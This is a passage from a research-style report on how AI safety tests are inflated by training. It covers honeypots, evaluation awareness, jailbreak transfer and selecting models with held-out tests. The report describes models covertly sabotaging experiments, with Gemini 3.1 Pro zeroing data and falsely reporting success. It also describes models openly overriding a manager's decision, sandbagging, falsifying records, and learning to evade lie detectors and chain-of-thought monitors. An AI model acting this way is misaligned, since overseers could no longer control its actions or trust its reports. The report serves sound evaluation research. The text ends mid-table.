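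The broader behaviour of these models is just as hard to interpret. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training, as one would expect if honeypot training had reduced misbehaviour only in situations like the honeypots. But Haiku 4.5 had also trained on honeypots and mentioned tests even more often than Sonnet 4.5, yet it was the best Claude model before Opus 4.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of misbehaviour. Anthropic had improved much else in its safety training by then, so comparing these production models cannot isolate the effect of the honeypots.

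A controlled comparison would give stronger evidence. A developer could train two copies of one model that differ only in whether their data includes honeypots, then suppress the same patterns in both. If misbehaviour increased more in the copy trained on honeypots, the honeypot training would be the likely cause. *Teaching Claude Why* already describes experimental copies that differ mainly in this way, so the experiment should be fairly easy to run.

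### The OpenAI and Apollo Research study

Training on a narrow set of scenarios can transfer quite widely. OpenAI and Apollo Research used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to cite a written specification and apply it in its reasoning. Their specification prohibited deceptive or covert actions and explained what to do when this prohibition conflicted with other goals. The training scenarios covered only one type of covert behaviour, secretly breaking rules.

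The researchers tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training in several ways. The evaluations covered sabotage, deliberate underperformance and cheating for reward, in settings such as software work, companies and strategic games.

| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Mentions of being tested before | Mentions of being tested after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
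| o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

These results look better than Anthropic's from training on honeypots, even though both teams trained on narrow sets of scenarios. One likely reason is that the OpenAI models learned principles they could apply elsewhere, whereas Anthropic's first dataset contained only examples. Another is that the 26 evaluations may resemble the training more than their subjects suggest, since they too were artificial scenarios designed to make covert behaviour useful. The available results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

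Some of the improvement may depend on o3's increased awareness of being tested. The researchers edited o3's written reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested, and found that such remarks made covert actions less likely.

However, stated awareness of being tested cannot explain most of the fall in covert actions. After training, o3 mentioned being tested in 4.5% of samples. Even if it would have acted covertly in all of these without that awareness, they account for only about a third of the 12.6-point fall. Awareness could explain more only if o3 often recognised a test without mentioning it, which the Sonnet 4.5 experiments suggest models sometimes do.

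The researchers also tested whether the training could suppress a goal that a model already had. They first trained o4-mini to sabotage its successor covertly, then applied the anti-scheming training. This largely stopped the sabotage, but when they tried further to provoke it, the model still broke its principles in some cases to pursue the hidden goal. They had not trained the model to resist correction, so this was an easier case than a model that understood the training's purpose and tried to preserve its goal.

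Later training partly undid the improvement. After more training on skills such as coding, o4-mini's rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, and the model treated its principles slightly more like suggestions. The rate is still far below the original 8.7%, but a developer who keeps training a model needs to repeat the test on the final version. Apollo Research concludes that the method as studied is not sufficient for future models.

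### Awareness that no one trained for

OpenAI later traced the awareness to an earlier stage of training. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026) examined a part of o3's training that came before any safety training and was meant only to improve the model's abilities. During this stage, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model said its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks tested alignment.

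The researchers use "metagaming" for a model's wider habit of reasoning about how someone outside the scenario might grade or monitor it. For example, a model given a programming task may wonder whether hidden tests will detect a shortcut. This reasoning probably helps models earn rewards in many kinds of training, which would explain why it appears without anyone intending it. Honeypot training is therefore less convincing as the full explanation for the awareness in Sonnet 4.5, though it may still have contributed.

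Metagaming doesn't always improve behaviour. A model may correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly decide that the testers want it to follow a dangerous instruction. In several of OpenAI's test scenarios, metagaming became much more common during training while misbehaviour stayed high or increased. So assessors can't correct a score by assuming that awareness always makes a model look safer.

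OpenAI then compared the model from the end of this stage with the released version of o3, which had also gone through safety training. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples. On a test of sandbagging, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. On a test of whether the model falsified records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and falsification from 95.2% to 0.7%.

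The falsification result is the most impressive gain and the hardest to interpret. The model may have learned to keep honest records for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about the grader while still acting on it. OpenAI says it cannot yet tell which happened.

To reduce a model's awareness of tests, a developer could penalise it for mentioning them, but OpenAI warns that this might only teach the model to avoid detection. The test results would then look better, but investigators would lose their best evidence for interpreting them. Anthropic avoided this particular problem with Opus 4.5 by removing suspected causes of the awareness from training without penalising the comments.

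More realistic tests are another remedy. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI found metagaming in about 0.03% of the model's turns, far less often than in its test scenes. If a developer built tests that the model could not tell apart from ordinary use, test awareness would have less effect on the results. Apollo Research reported in July 2026, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, that commercial reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking, so the need for such tests may grow.

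### Newly built scenes in 2026

By 2026, Anthropic had applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Opus 4.5, and the original blackmail scenes were no longer very informative about those models. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from six companies for misconduct in new scenes.

In one scene, a model managing experiments at an AI laboratory has objected to a planned training run on ethical grounds, and its manager has overruled it. The researchers ran the scene 20 times with each of 12 models and counted how often each model interfered without permission. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered 19 times and concealed it 11 times. In one of these cases, it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted this only when the manager asked directly.

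None of the five Claude models interfered covertly in their combined 100 runs, but they interfered openly in 39. In these runs the model typically blocked or altered the experiment and told the team. Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 of its 20 runs, and Opus 4.7 in only two. Open interference is much less dangerous than sabotage because people can reverse it, but the model has still overridden a decision that was not its to make. Good results on the old honeypots would not have predicted how often this happened.

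Anthropic's models didn't covertly sabotage the experiment, but neither did models from OpenAI, xAI or DeepSeek, so this scenario provides little evidence for any one company's training method.

The rates are also unsuitable for ranking models. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenes that produced misconduct, and they developed this one mainly with Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model may have scored better because nobody had adapted the scene to it. A model that showed no misconduct in 20 runs could still have a true rate above 10%.

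Gemini 3.1 Pro also mentioned suspecting a test more often than any other model, in 12 of its 20 runs. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. Suspecting a test therefore did not guarantee good behaviour in this scene, but there were too few runs to tell whether it made sabotage more or less likely.

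## Measuring coverage and transfer

Anthropic needed a broader assessment to discover that its gain from training on honeypots was mostly score inflation. An assessor can plan a similar check for any safety test, ideally before training starts:

1. List the dimensions along which situations in the construct vary.
2. Mark which situations the test samples and which the training data samples.
3. Build untrained variants at increasing distance from the training data.
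4. Run the model from before the training and the model from after it on every set, and compare the gains.

### The coverage table

Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot to refuse to help with online scams. An invented coverage table might look like this:

| Dimension | Situations in the construct | In the test | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Phishing emails, fake shops, romance scams, invoice fraud | Phishing, fake shops, romance scams | Phishing, fake shops |
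| Language | English, Spanish, Hindi | English | English, Spanish |
| Format | Direct request, role play, encoded text | Direct request, role play | Direct request, role play |
| Length | Single message, long conversation | Single message | Single message |
| Tools | None, web search, email account | None | None |
| Type of attacker | Copies a known prompt, rewords after a refusal, runs an automated search | Copies a known prompt | Copies a known prompt |

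English phishing prompts appear in both the test and the training data, so the model's score on them is weak evidence of how it handles anything else. Its score on romance scams is more informative, because the developer tested the model on them without training it on them. The model may have learned to resist scams in Spanish, but this test can't confirm it. Nobody has trained or tested the model on long conversations or with an email account, so the assessor should make no claim about either until some test variants cover them.

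The table lists each dimension separately, which makes coverage look better than it is. The situations in the second column can combine in 648 ways, and the test samples at most six of them. No assessor can test all 648, and some combinations hardly ever occur, so assessors should choose which to test by how common each one is and how much harm it could do. Existing benchmarks give little help with judging harm. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 they reviewed distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels in a principled way.

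An outside assessor can fill in the last column only if the developer describes the training data. The description should include any data the developer chose for its effect on the test score.

### Variants at increasing distance

| Variant | Example | What it suggests if the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded item | The same phishing request in different words | The model learned the wording |
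| New item of the same form | A request to imitate a different bank, again in one English message | The model learned particular requests |
| New form | A request spread over a long conversation, or made in Hindi | The model learned to refuse only in a familiar format |
| Case from real use | A real conversation in which someone sought help with a scam | The staged requests differ from real ones in some way that matters |

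The order is only a rough guide, as the past-tense attacks showed, so the assessor has to measure the gain at each distance.

Real cases matter because benchmark prompts are unlike most of what people type. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But most of those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so developers' own monitoring is the main source of examples.

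### The transferred share

A simple ratio summarises how much of a gain reaches the variants:

transferred share = gain on untrained variants ÷ gain on the trained test

Suppose training lowers the success rate of attacks used in training from 40% to 4%, and that of attacks not used in training from 38% to 30%. The reductions are 36 and 8 percentage points, so the transferred share is 8/36, or about 22%.

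An assessor should calculate the share separately for each distance and report its margin of error. With 100 attacks in the untrained set, the 8-point gain has a margin of about 13 points either way, so the true share could be anywhere from below zero to nearly 60%. With 1,000 attacks, the range narrows to between about 11% and 34%. Comparing the two versions of the model on each prompt usually narrows it further.

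The ratio is also misleading when the two sets of attacks have different success rates before training. If the success rate of untrained attacks had fallen from 10% to 1%, the ratio would be 9/36, or 25%, even though training stopped nine in ten successful attacks in both sets. The assessor should therefore report proportional reductions as well. In the first example, these are 90% for trained attacks and 21% for untrained ones, which confirms that little of the gain transferred.

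Kaur proposes that developers publish the gap between the success rates of known and novel attacks, along with how consistently the model responds to rewordings of the same request. In the example, the gap after training is 26 points. The gap is easy to calculate and doesn't require an earlier version of the model, but it can't separate the effect of training from a difference in difficulty that existed before training. The transferred share at least partly separates them because it uses the scores from before training.

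In practice, transferred shares vary widely. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports an experiment on OLMoE, a small open model, with three structurally different jailbreaks labelled Flip, Deepin and Pers. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model against each jailbreak and tested each copy on all three, using harmful requests that were not in the training data. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher means safer. The percentages in brackets are transferred shares calculated from the scores.

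| Training | Tested on Flip | Tested on Deepin | Tested on Pers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Flip | 1.00 | 0.30 (6%) | 0.18 (−3%) |
| Deepin | 0.44 (30%) | 0.99 | 0.22 (3%) |
| Pers | 0.55 (43%) | 0.54 (38%) | 0.96 |

Each copy almost perfectly resisted the jailbreak it was trained on, even with new requests, so a test on new items of the same form would have suggested complete success. Training on Pers gave substantial protection against Flip, but training on Flip gave none against Pers, so an assessor can't infer transfer in one direction from transfer in the other. Training on a mixture of the jailbreaks produced strong resistance to all three.

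The choice of training attacks matters even when everything else stays the same. *CHASE* (2026) trained the same defence twice, once on attacks produced by PAIR, an existing method that refines a prompt over repeated attempts, and once on attacks that a second model had discovered through reinforcement learning. The version trained on PAIR did well against PAIR but much worse against methods that work differently. It reduced attack success by 28.6% on average, compared with 43.2% for the other version.

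Some defences transfer almost completely to attacks they weren't trained on. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes one that selects and rescales parts of a model's attention mechanism, which determines how the model combines information from different parts of a text. When trained only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, it rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. Adding human-written and automatically generated jailbreaks to the training data raised this only to 96.58%. Both versions wrongly refused about 10% of the requests in an over-refusal test. A model may therefore still resist a family of attacks that its developer left out of the training data.

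### How the verdict depends on the test

For a safeguard test, the value of a 22% share depends on how often people use the trained attacks. The table applies the success rates from the invented example to three different mixtures of real attempts:

| Trained attacks as a share of real attempts | Overall success before training | Overall success after training | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
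| 90% | 39.8% | 6.6% | 83% |
| 50% | 39.0% | 17.0% | 56% |
| 10% | 38.2% | 27.4% | 28% |

Training was clearly worthwhile in the first case and modestly useful in the last. But the mixture of attacks can change after release, so a developer should not rely on last year's. If attackers abandon the methods that no longer work, overall success moves towards 30% in every row.

Capability test results should be read more strictly. Suppose training lowers a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pathogens from 70% to 30%, but lowers its accuracy on open-ended questions about the same facts only from 60% to 56%. The transferred share is the 4-point drop divided by the 40-point drop, or 10%. Someone who wants the information will ask in whatever form works, so the assessor should estimate capability from the 56%, not the average of the two scores. Even a share near 100% would not replace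 a fine-tuning check, because a model that refused the whole subject would fail both kinds of question even if it still knew the answers.

Training on a behavioural test is useful only if it improves behaviour in untrained cases. If misbehaviour fell from 40% to 4% in the trained scenes and from 38% to 30% elsewhere, the useful improvement would be eight percentage points. The 4% would be of no use as an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in deployment.

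### Sample sizes for rare failures

Some failures are so rare that a test may not reveal any. If a model fails in a proportion p of cases, the chance that it passes all n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fails once in 1,000 cases would pass all 520 of AdvBench's prompts 59% of the time.

If a model fails independent trials at a rate p, an assessor needs at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) trials, or about 3/p when p is small, to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. For a failure rate of 1%, that is 299 trials.

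Kaur also calculates how far a clean record should change an assessor's mind. The calculation compares a riskier model, which fails at rate p, with a safer one that fails half as often. After n clean trials, the odds that the assessor is dealing with the riskier model shrink by a factor of

[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

At a failure rate of 1%, each clean trial lowers the odds by about half a per cent, so it takes 458 trials to lower them tenfold. Repeating both calculations at other rates reproduces Kaur's table:

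| What the clean record should achieve | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the riskier model | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Leave a model that fails at rate p less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Lower the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Lower the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

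The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which is enough to support every claim in the first column, only the weakest in the second, and none in the others. A developer can always report an upper limit on the failure rate instead. If n trials produce no failures, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n, so 520 trials without a failure show that the rate is probably below 0.57%.

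A transfer check needs even more trials because it compares two versions of a model. An assessor needs about 3,679 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that training has halved a 1% failure rate. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is only 23%.

All these figures assume independent trials. Prompt variants that a language model writes from a few templates tend to succeed or fail together. The usual correction is to divide the number of variants by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between them. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, 2,000 prompts provide about as much information as 590 independent ones. An expert who tries 100 prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has carried out one trial, because the prompts depend on each other.

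Reports also need to state what they are counting. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic counted four failures among 328 prompts. But the testers sampled five answers to each prompt, so readers can't work out the failure rate per answer, which is the rate users experience.

### Faults in transfer checks

A variant from another benchmark isn't necessarily independent. *DRAFT* (2026) tested models that judge whether an AI agent has behaved safely. After training on the ASSEBench benchmark, both the researchers' method and ordinary fine-tuning did well on a second benchmark, R-Judge. The researchers had expected this because the two benchmarks contain very similar records of agents' actions and similar risks. On a third benchmark, AuraGen, ordinary fine-tuning did much worse. Testing only on R-Judge would have made ordinary fine-tuning appear to transfer well.

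The same problem arises when one team, or one language model, writes both the training data and the variants. A writer's habits, such as always stating the harmful purpose in the first sentence, will appear in both, and the model being trained can learn to rely on them. It helps if another team writes the variants with a different model and without seeing the training data.

Graders can share faults too. If closely related models grade answers during training and in the transfer check, the trained model may have learned what that family of graders rates highly. Its score would then rise on every variant. Hiding the trained model's name stops the grader from favouring it by name, but doesn't help the grader catch errors that both models miss.

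In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used an OpenAI model to judge answers from 15 models made by four companies, including OpenAI. They acknowledged that the judge might favour OpenAI's models. With a second OpenAI judge, only five of the 105 pairs of models changed order, but that check would not have revealed a bias common to OpenAI's models. Their ranking's agreement with an earlier one from Petri, Anthropic's audit tool, is more reassuring: the two matched on 53 of the 55 pairs that both covered. When Anthropic used Petri to compare Claude Opus 4.5 with other companies' models, it averaged the scores of three graders, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

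Human graders are a useful check, but they may disagree. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. One, who worked on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to identify what counted as harm.

New variants may also be harder than the original items. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested several safety filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones written by the researchers. Every filter did worse on the new prompts, by at least 6.5 percentage points. The filters may have learned the public prompts, or the new ones may have been harder, because they disguised their purpose in a professional setting while the public ones were openly harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*,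 argue that many conclusions drawn from attack success rates rest on mismatched comparisons of this kind. Running both sets on the version of the model from before training shows how much harder the new set was to begin with.

Evaluation awareness can invalidate the whole procedure, because a model that recognizes tests could bring the transferred share close to 100% without behaving any better in ordinary use. Conversations that began with real users are more likely to reveal this problem than additional staged variants.

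### Cases from real use

The sycophancy test that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.5 contains 260 turns from real conversations in several languages. Some users believed they had made a great scientific discovery or had a supernatural experience. The earlier conversation can include answers that endorsed the user's beliefs, in which case the new model has to disagree with what appear to be its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 grades the result.

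Anthropic's post on protecting users' wellbeing reports results from both simulated and real conversations. When another AI model played the user, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 all scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. In the real conversations, which had already gone wrong, Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. The simulated results gave little indication of how often the models would go along with such conversations.

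Recovering from a bad start is harder than avoiding one, so the difference doesn't measure score inflation. To calculate how much of the improvement transferred, an assessor would also need the older model's score on the same real conversations. Anthropic gives such scores for a companion test about suicide and self-harm. Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, the rate of appropriate responses rose from 56% to 86% in long artificial conversations and from 36% to 91% in real ones that had already drifted. The gain was larger in the real conversations, so an improvement isn't always smaller outside artificial tests. But these are two different production models, so an assessor can't tell from the figures which part of the training was responsible.

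A test built from real conversations can still be narrow, depending on how the developer selects them. Suppose two models each flatter users in 10% of conversations, but in different ones. If the developer replays only the conversations in which the older model flattered users, the newer model will look far better, although the two are equally sycophantic overall. According to the system card, Anthropic chose conversations in which Claude had responded sycophantically. But according to the later post, which apparently describes the same test, Anthropic did not specifically filter for inappropriate responses. An assessor would need to know which account is right before drawing strong conclusions from an improvement.

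Anthropic has since used this kind of test to check some of its own training. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal advice, and in 25% of those about relationships. The researchers identified ways users pushed back, such as supplying a flood of one-sided detail, and built artificial relationship conversations around them for training. They then tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it also improved on other subjects. The test therefore covered transfer from artificial to real conversations and from relationships to other subjects. But Claude models graded the answers in both training and testing, and Anthropic had no copy of Opus 4.7 trained without the new data, so it makes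 no claim about how much of the improvement the data caused.

Testing on a representative sample of conversations avoids the bias that comes from collecting past failures. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method that replays randomly chosen ChatGPT conversations and has an unreleased model write the next answer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compared this method with OpenAI's usual test, which uses real prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases, the frequency of a kind of prohibited content changed by at least half after a release. The random sample correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in seven. Selected failures may therefore be useful for finding weaknesses but poor for predicting whether a new model will misbehave more or less often. The replayed conversations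 also raised about as much suspicion in the model that it was being tested as ordinary use did, and far less than traditional tests did.

The method has made large errors. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its search tool as a calculator 1.7 times per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the live system, such as tools that behave differently. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, partly because many of the rates barely changed.

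Outside assessors rarely have access to private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Using about 100,000 of them, they predicted real rates of misbehaviour to within a factor of about three on average. By the 3/p rule, a sample of that size has a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs in 0.003% of answers. Errors were far larger for failures involving tools and long tasks, which are scarce in WildChat. Developers can also train on WildChat because it is public, so an assessor has to ask whether they did.

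## Deciding which tests to train on and which to hold back

An assessor can calculate a transferred share only if some tests have stayed out of training. But holding a test back has a cost, because every failure it finds is also an example the model could have learned from. When a model fails a test, the developer has three choices:

- train on the test, by penalising the failures or adding corrected answers to the training data
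- change the training method and retest, as Anthropic did when it took honeypots out of the training for Claude Opus 4.5
- discard the model and train another one by a different method.

The first choice changes the model until it passes. The other two use the test only to decide which method or model to keep.

### Selecting models with a test

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 post about using imperfect tests in training, summarises an argument by Matt MacDermott that selecting with a test can be much safer than training on it. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.)

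Suppose a developer has a long list of training methods, and 10% of them produce an aligned model, one that does what its developers intend even when nobody is checking. The developer also has a test that is right 90% of the time: 90% of aligned models pass it and 90% of misaligned models fail. The developer picks a method at random, trains a model, discards it if it fails, and repeats this until a model passes. If 1,000 models went through the test, the results would be:

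| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained | 100 | 900 |
| Models that pass | 90 | 90 |

Half of the 180 models that pass are aligned, so a pass raises the chance of alignment from 10% to 50%.

Now suppose the developer penalises every model during training for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, meaning that a small change to a misaligned model's weights can make the model pass without making it aligned. Training will tend to find that change. Nearly all 900 misaligned models then pass along with the 100 aligned ones, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%.

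Selection works better here because it doesn't change the models, so the test is still wrong only 10% of the time. It is also expensive, because only 18% of the models pass and the developer has to train between five and six on average to get one that does. That may be affordable for a short fine-tuning stage, but few companies would discard several complete versions of their largest model.

The benefit of selection also depends heavily on the starting assumptions:

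| Methods that produce an aligned model | How many times likelier an aligned model is to pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 50% |
| 10% | 2 | 18% |
| 1% | 9 | 8% |
| 1% | 2 | 2% |

In the last row, selection doubles the chance of alignment, but only to about 2%. A developer who believes that good methods are this rare, or that tests are this weak, can't rely on discarding models that fail. Adding tests helps if their errors are unrelated. In the original example, a second test of the same quality would raise the chance of alignment from 50% to 90%, though the developer would have to train 11 models on average to find one that passed both.

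### When training on the test does better

The case for training on the test starts from the same arithmetic, written as odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds of alignment before the test × (chance that an aligned model passes ÷ chance that a misaligned model passes)

In MacDermott's example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio in brackets is 90% ÷ 10%, or 9, which gives even odds. Training on the test usually reduces this ratio, because more misaligned models learn to pass. But it can also improve the odds before the test by aligning some models that would otherwise have been misaligned. Training on the test is the better choice when it raises the odds before the test by a larger factor than it reduces the ratio.

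| Approach | Aligned before the test | Ratio | Aligned among models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the test back | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Train on it, with no real improvement | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Train on it, with some real improvement | 40% | 2 | 57% |
| Train on it, with a large real improvement | 60% | 1 | 60% |

In the last row, every model passes, so the test is useless as evidence, yet the developer is more likely to end up with an aligned model than if they had held the test back. The break-even point for a test that training ruins completely is 50%. Below that, the developer would have done better to select, provided they could afford the extra models. If they can afford only one attempt, the case for training is stronger, because an accurate test is of little use to a developer who will release the model whether it passes or fails.

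Training can also make passing a test evidence against alignment. Suppose a test passes models that admit to few mistakes. An aligned model with small flaws will report them, while a misaligned one can learn to report nothing. If 10% of models are aligned, and half of the aligned models and all of the misaligned ones pass, a model that passes has only about a 5% chance of being aligned.

MacDermott assumes that a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass. Even if so, whether to train on a test or hold it back also depends on whether a small change could make the model aligned instead, and on which of these two outcomes the rest of the training favours. A test may be harder to fake early in training, when the model is weaker, and good habits learned then may last. Nobody can measure these factors directly in a real model, so the argument depends on experiments.

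*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes several experiments that suggest the quality of the test makes a large difference. FAR, a research group, labeled training data with a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity. Human raters in this setting preferred lies that the detector missed. In one form of reinforcement learning, models trained with a detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. With a detector that caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. Keeping the model close to an honest starting version had a similar effect. But a model that lies up to a quarter of the time is still far from honest, and the detector is likely to miss the lies that remain.

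Using several tests with different blind spots may also make evasion harder. In an OpenAI experiment, researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed that it was cheating on coding tasks. The model learned to cheat without writing about it. A commenter, Josh Levy, pointed out that the monitor saw the model's reasoning but not its actions, so hiding the reasoning may have been the easiest way to avoid the penalty. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to plant hidden flaws in code, with one monitor that read the finished code and another that also read the reasoning. The model learned to use its reasoning against either monitor alone, but not against both together. The post concludes that developers should be more open to training on strong, varied tests, while keeping others back.

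### Successive attempts are not independent

The 50% figure depends on the developer drawing each method independently from a list where 10% are known to work. In practice, the same people think of the methods and apply them to similar models trained on similar text. If one method fails for a reason that nobody understands, the next may well fail for the same reason.

Suppose the developer thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, so that 19% of methods work, or hard, so that only 1% do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But each failure makes the hard case more likely. If ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the chance that it is aligned is only about 25%. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will end up with an aligned model 38% of the time.

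An assessor therefore needs to know how many models failed before one passed, and how much the models differed. If a developer repeats a noisy test on one misaligned model that has a 10% chance of passing each time, the model has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, without the developer having learned anything new about it.

### How a held-out test wears out

Developers usually use the last test result to choose the next method, continue after a method passes, and select the version with the best score. A held-out test can lose its value as evidence this way even if no model ever trains on it.

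Suppose a developer makes several versions of a model, all of which misbehave in exactly 10% of cases. It runs each one on a test of 200 staged scenes and keeps the version with the lowest score. By chance, some versions will do better than 10%, and the more versions there are, the better the best one will look:

| Versions tested | Average score of the best version | True rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
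| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 8% | 10% |
| 20 | 6% | 10% |
| 150 | 5% | 10% |

With 150 versions, the reported rate of misbehaviour falls by half, although no version is better than the others. On a fresh test, the same model would again misbehave about 10% of the time.

If the versions really differ, selection brings some improvement too. Suppose their true rates average 10%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The version with the best result out of 20 would then score about 4.5% but have a true rate of about 7.5%. The developer would be right to choose that version, but reporting 4.5% would understate its true rate.

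A larger test reduces this problem. With 2,000 scenes, the best of 20 identical versions would score almost 9%. But size doesn't help with the other cause of wear, which is that developers learn what raises the score. After many rounds, they have kept the methods that suit this test and dropped the rest, so any blind spot in the test has influenced the result.

Automation makes both problems more pressing, because an AI system can try hundreds of versions in the time a human team needs for a few. In an earlier 2026 study of automated research, Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research was shifting from generating ideas to designing measures that automated researchers could optimise without overfitting, which means improving only the score.

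### AI researchers with held-out tests

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran a large experiment of this kind in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic's site lists under the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would fix ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks, in open models with two to seven billion parameters.

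Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, described a new method, and submitted its code to an automated monitor for approval. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate evaluator for scoring. The agents could not train on answers from a stronger model or on any benchmark data.

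The tests had different roles:

| Test | What the agents could see | How the researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five safety benchmarks per fault | Their names, what they measured and the model's scores, but none of the test questions | The agents tried to raise the combined score |
| Three tests of general ability | Whether the model had passed | To reject methods that clearly damaged the model |
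| One held-out benchmark per fault | Neither its questions nor its results | To choose one of the leading methods for further tests |
| Petri, Anthropic's automated audit tool | No results during the search | As the final test of the chosen method |

The combined score used the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each benchmark:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (best possible score − original score)

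The evaluator combined the shares using a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so the agents needed methods that improved every benchmark. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40%.

Chen and colleagues stored the held-out questions under a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read. For all ten faults, the agents' top-ranked method also beat the original model on the held-out benchmark. The researchers then chose the method with the best held-out score from several leading ones. As they acknowledge, this made the held-out benchmark a selection test, so they relied on Petri for the final result. The chosen methods did better than the original model on almost every fault and conversation length, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

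This is good evidence that optimising for tests can produce real improvement, since nobody had selected the methods by their Petri results. The evidence from the held-out benchmarks is more uneven. The prompt injection benchmark used tasks with software tools, which the agents' own benchmarks lacked, but the power-seeking benchmark consisted of more games from a benchmark the agents were already optimising for. The audits were also staged, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 playing the user and grading the results.

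The check on general ability was loose. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but with only 200 questions, none of the drops was large enough to fail the check.

### What happened with only one benchmark

Chen and colleagues also had a team of agents optimise for a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark in the set and widened the gap by 11.9% on the third.

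They repeated this with jailbreaks, giving each of three teams a different benchmark. Every team raised its score on its own benchmark, but the average change was close to zero on benchmarks the winning methods had not been optimised for. The agents never saw a test question in any of these experiments. Hiding the questions therefore does not prevent score inflation when a developer can submit as many models as it likes and see the score each time.

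Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a safer model. For two faults, the researchers ran Petri on methods from different points in the agents' ranking. The ratings run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
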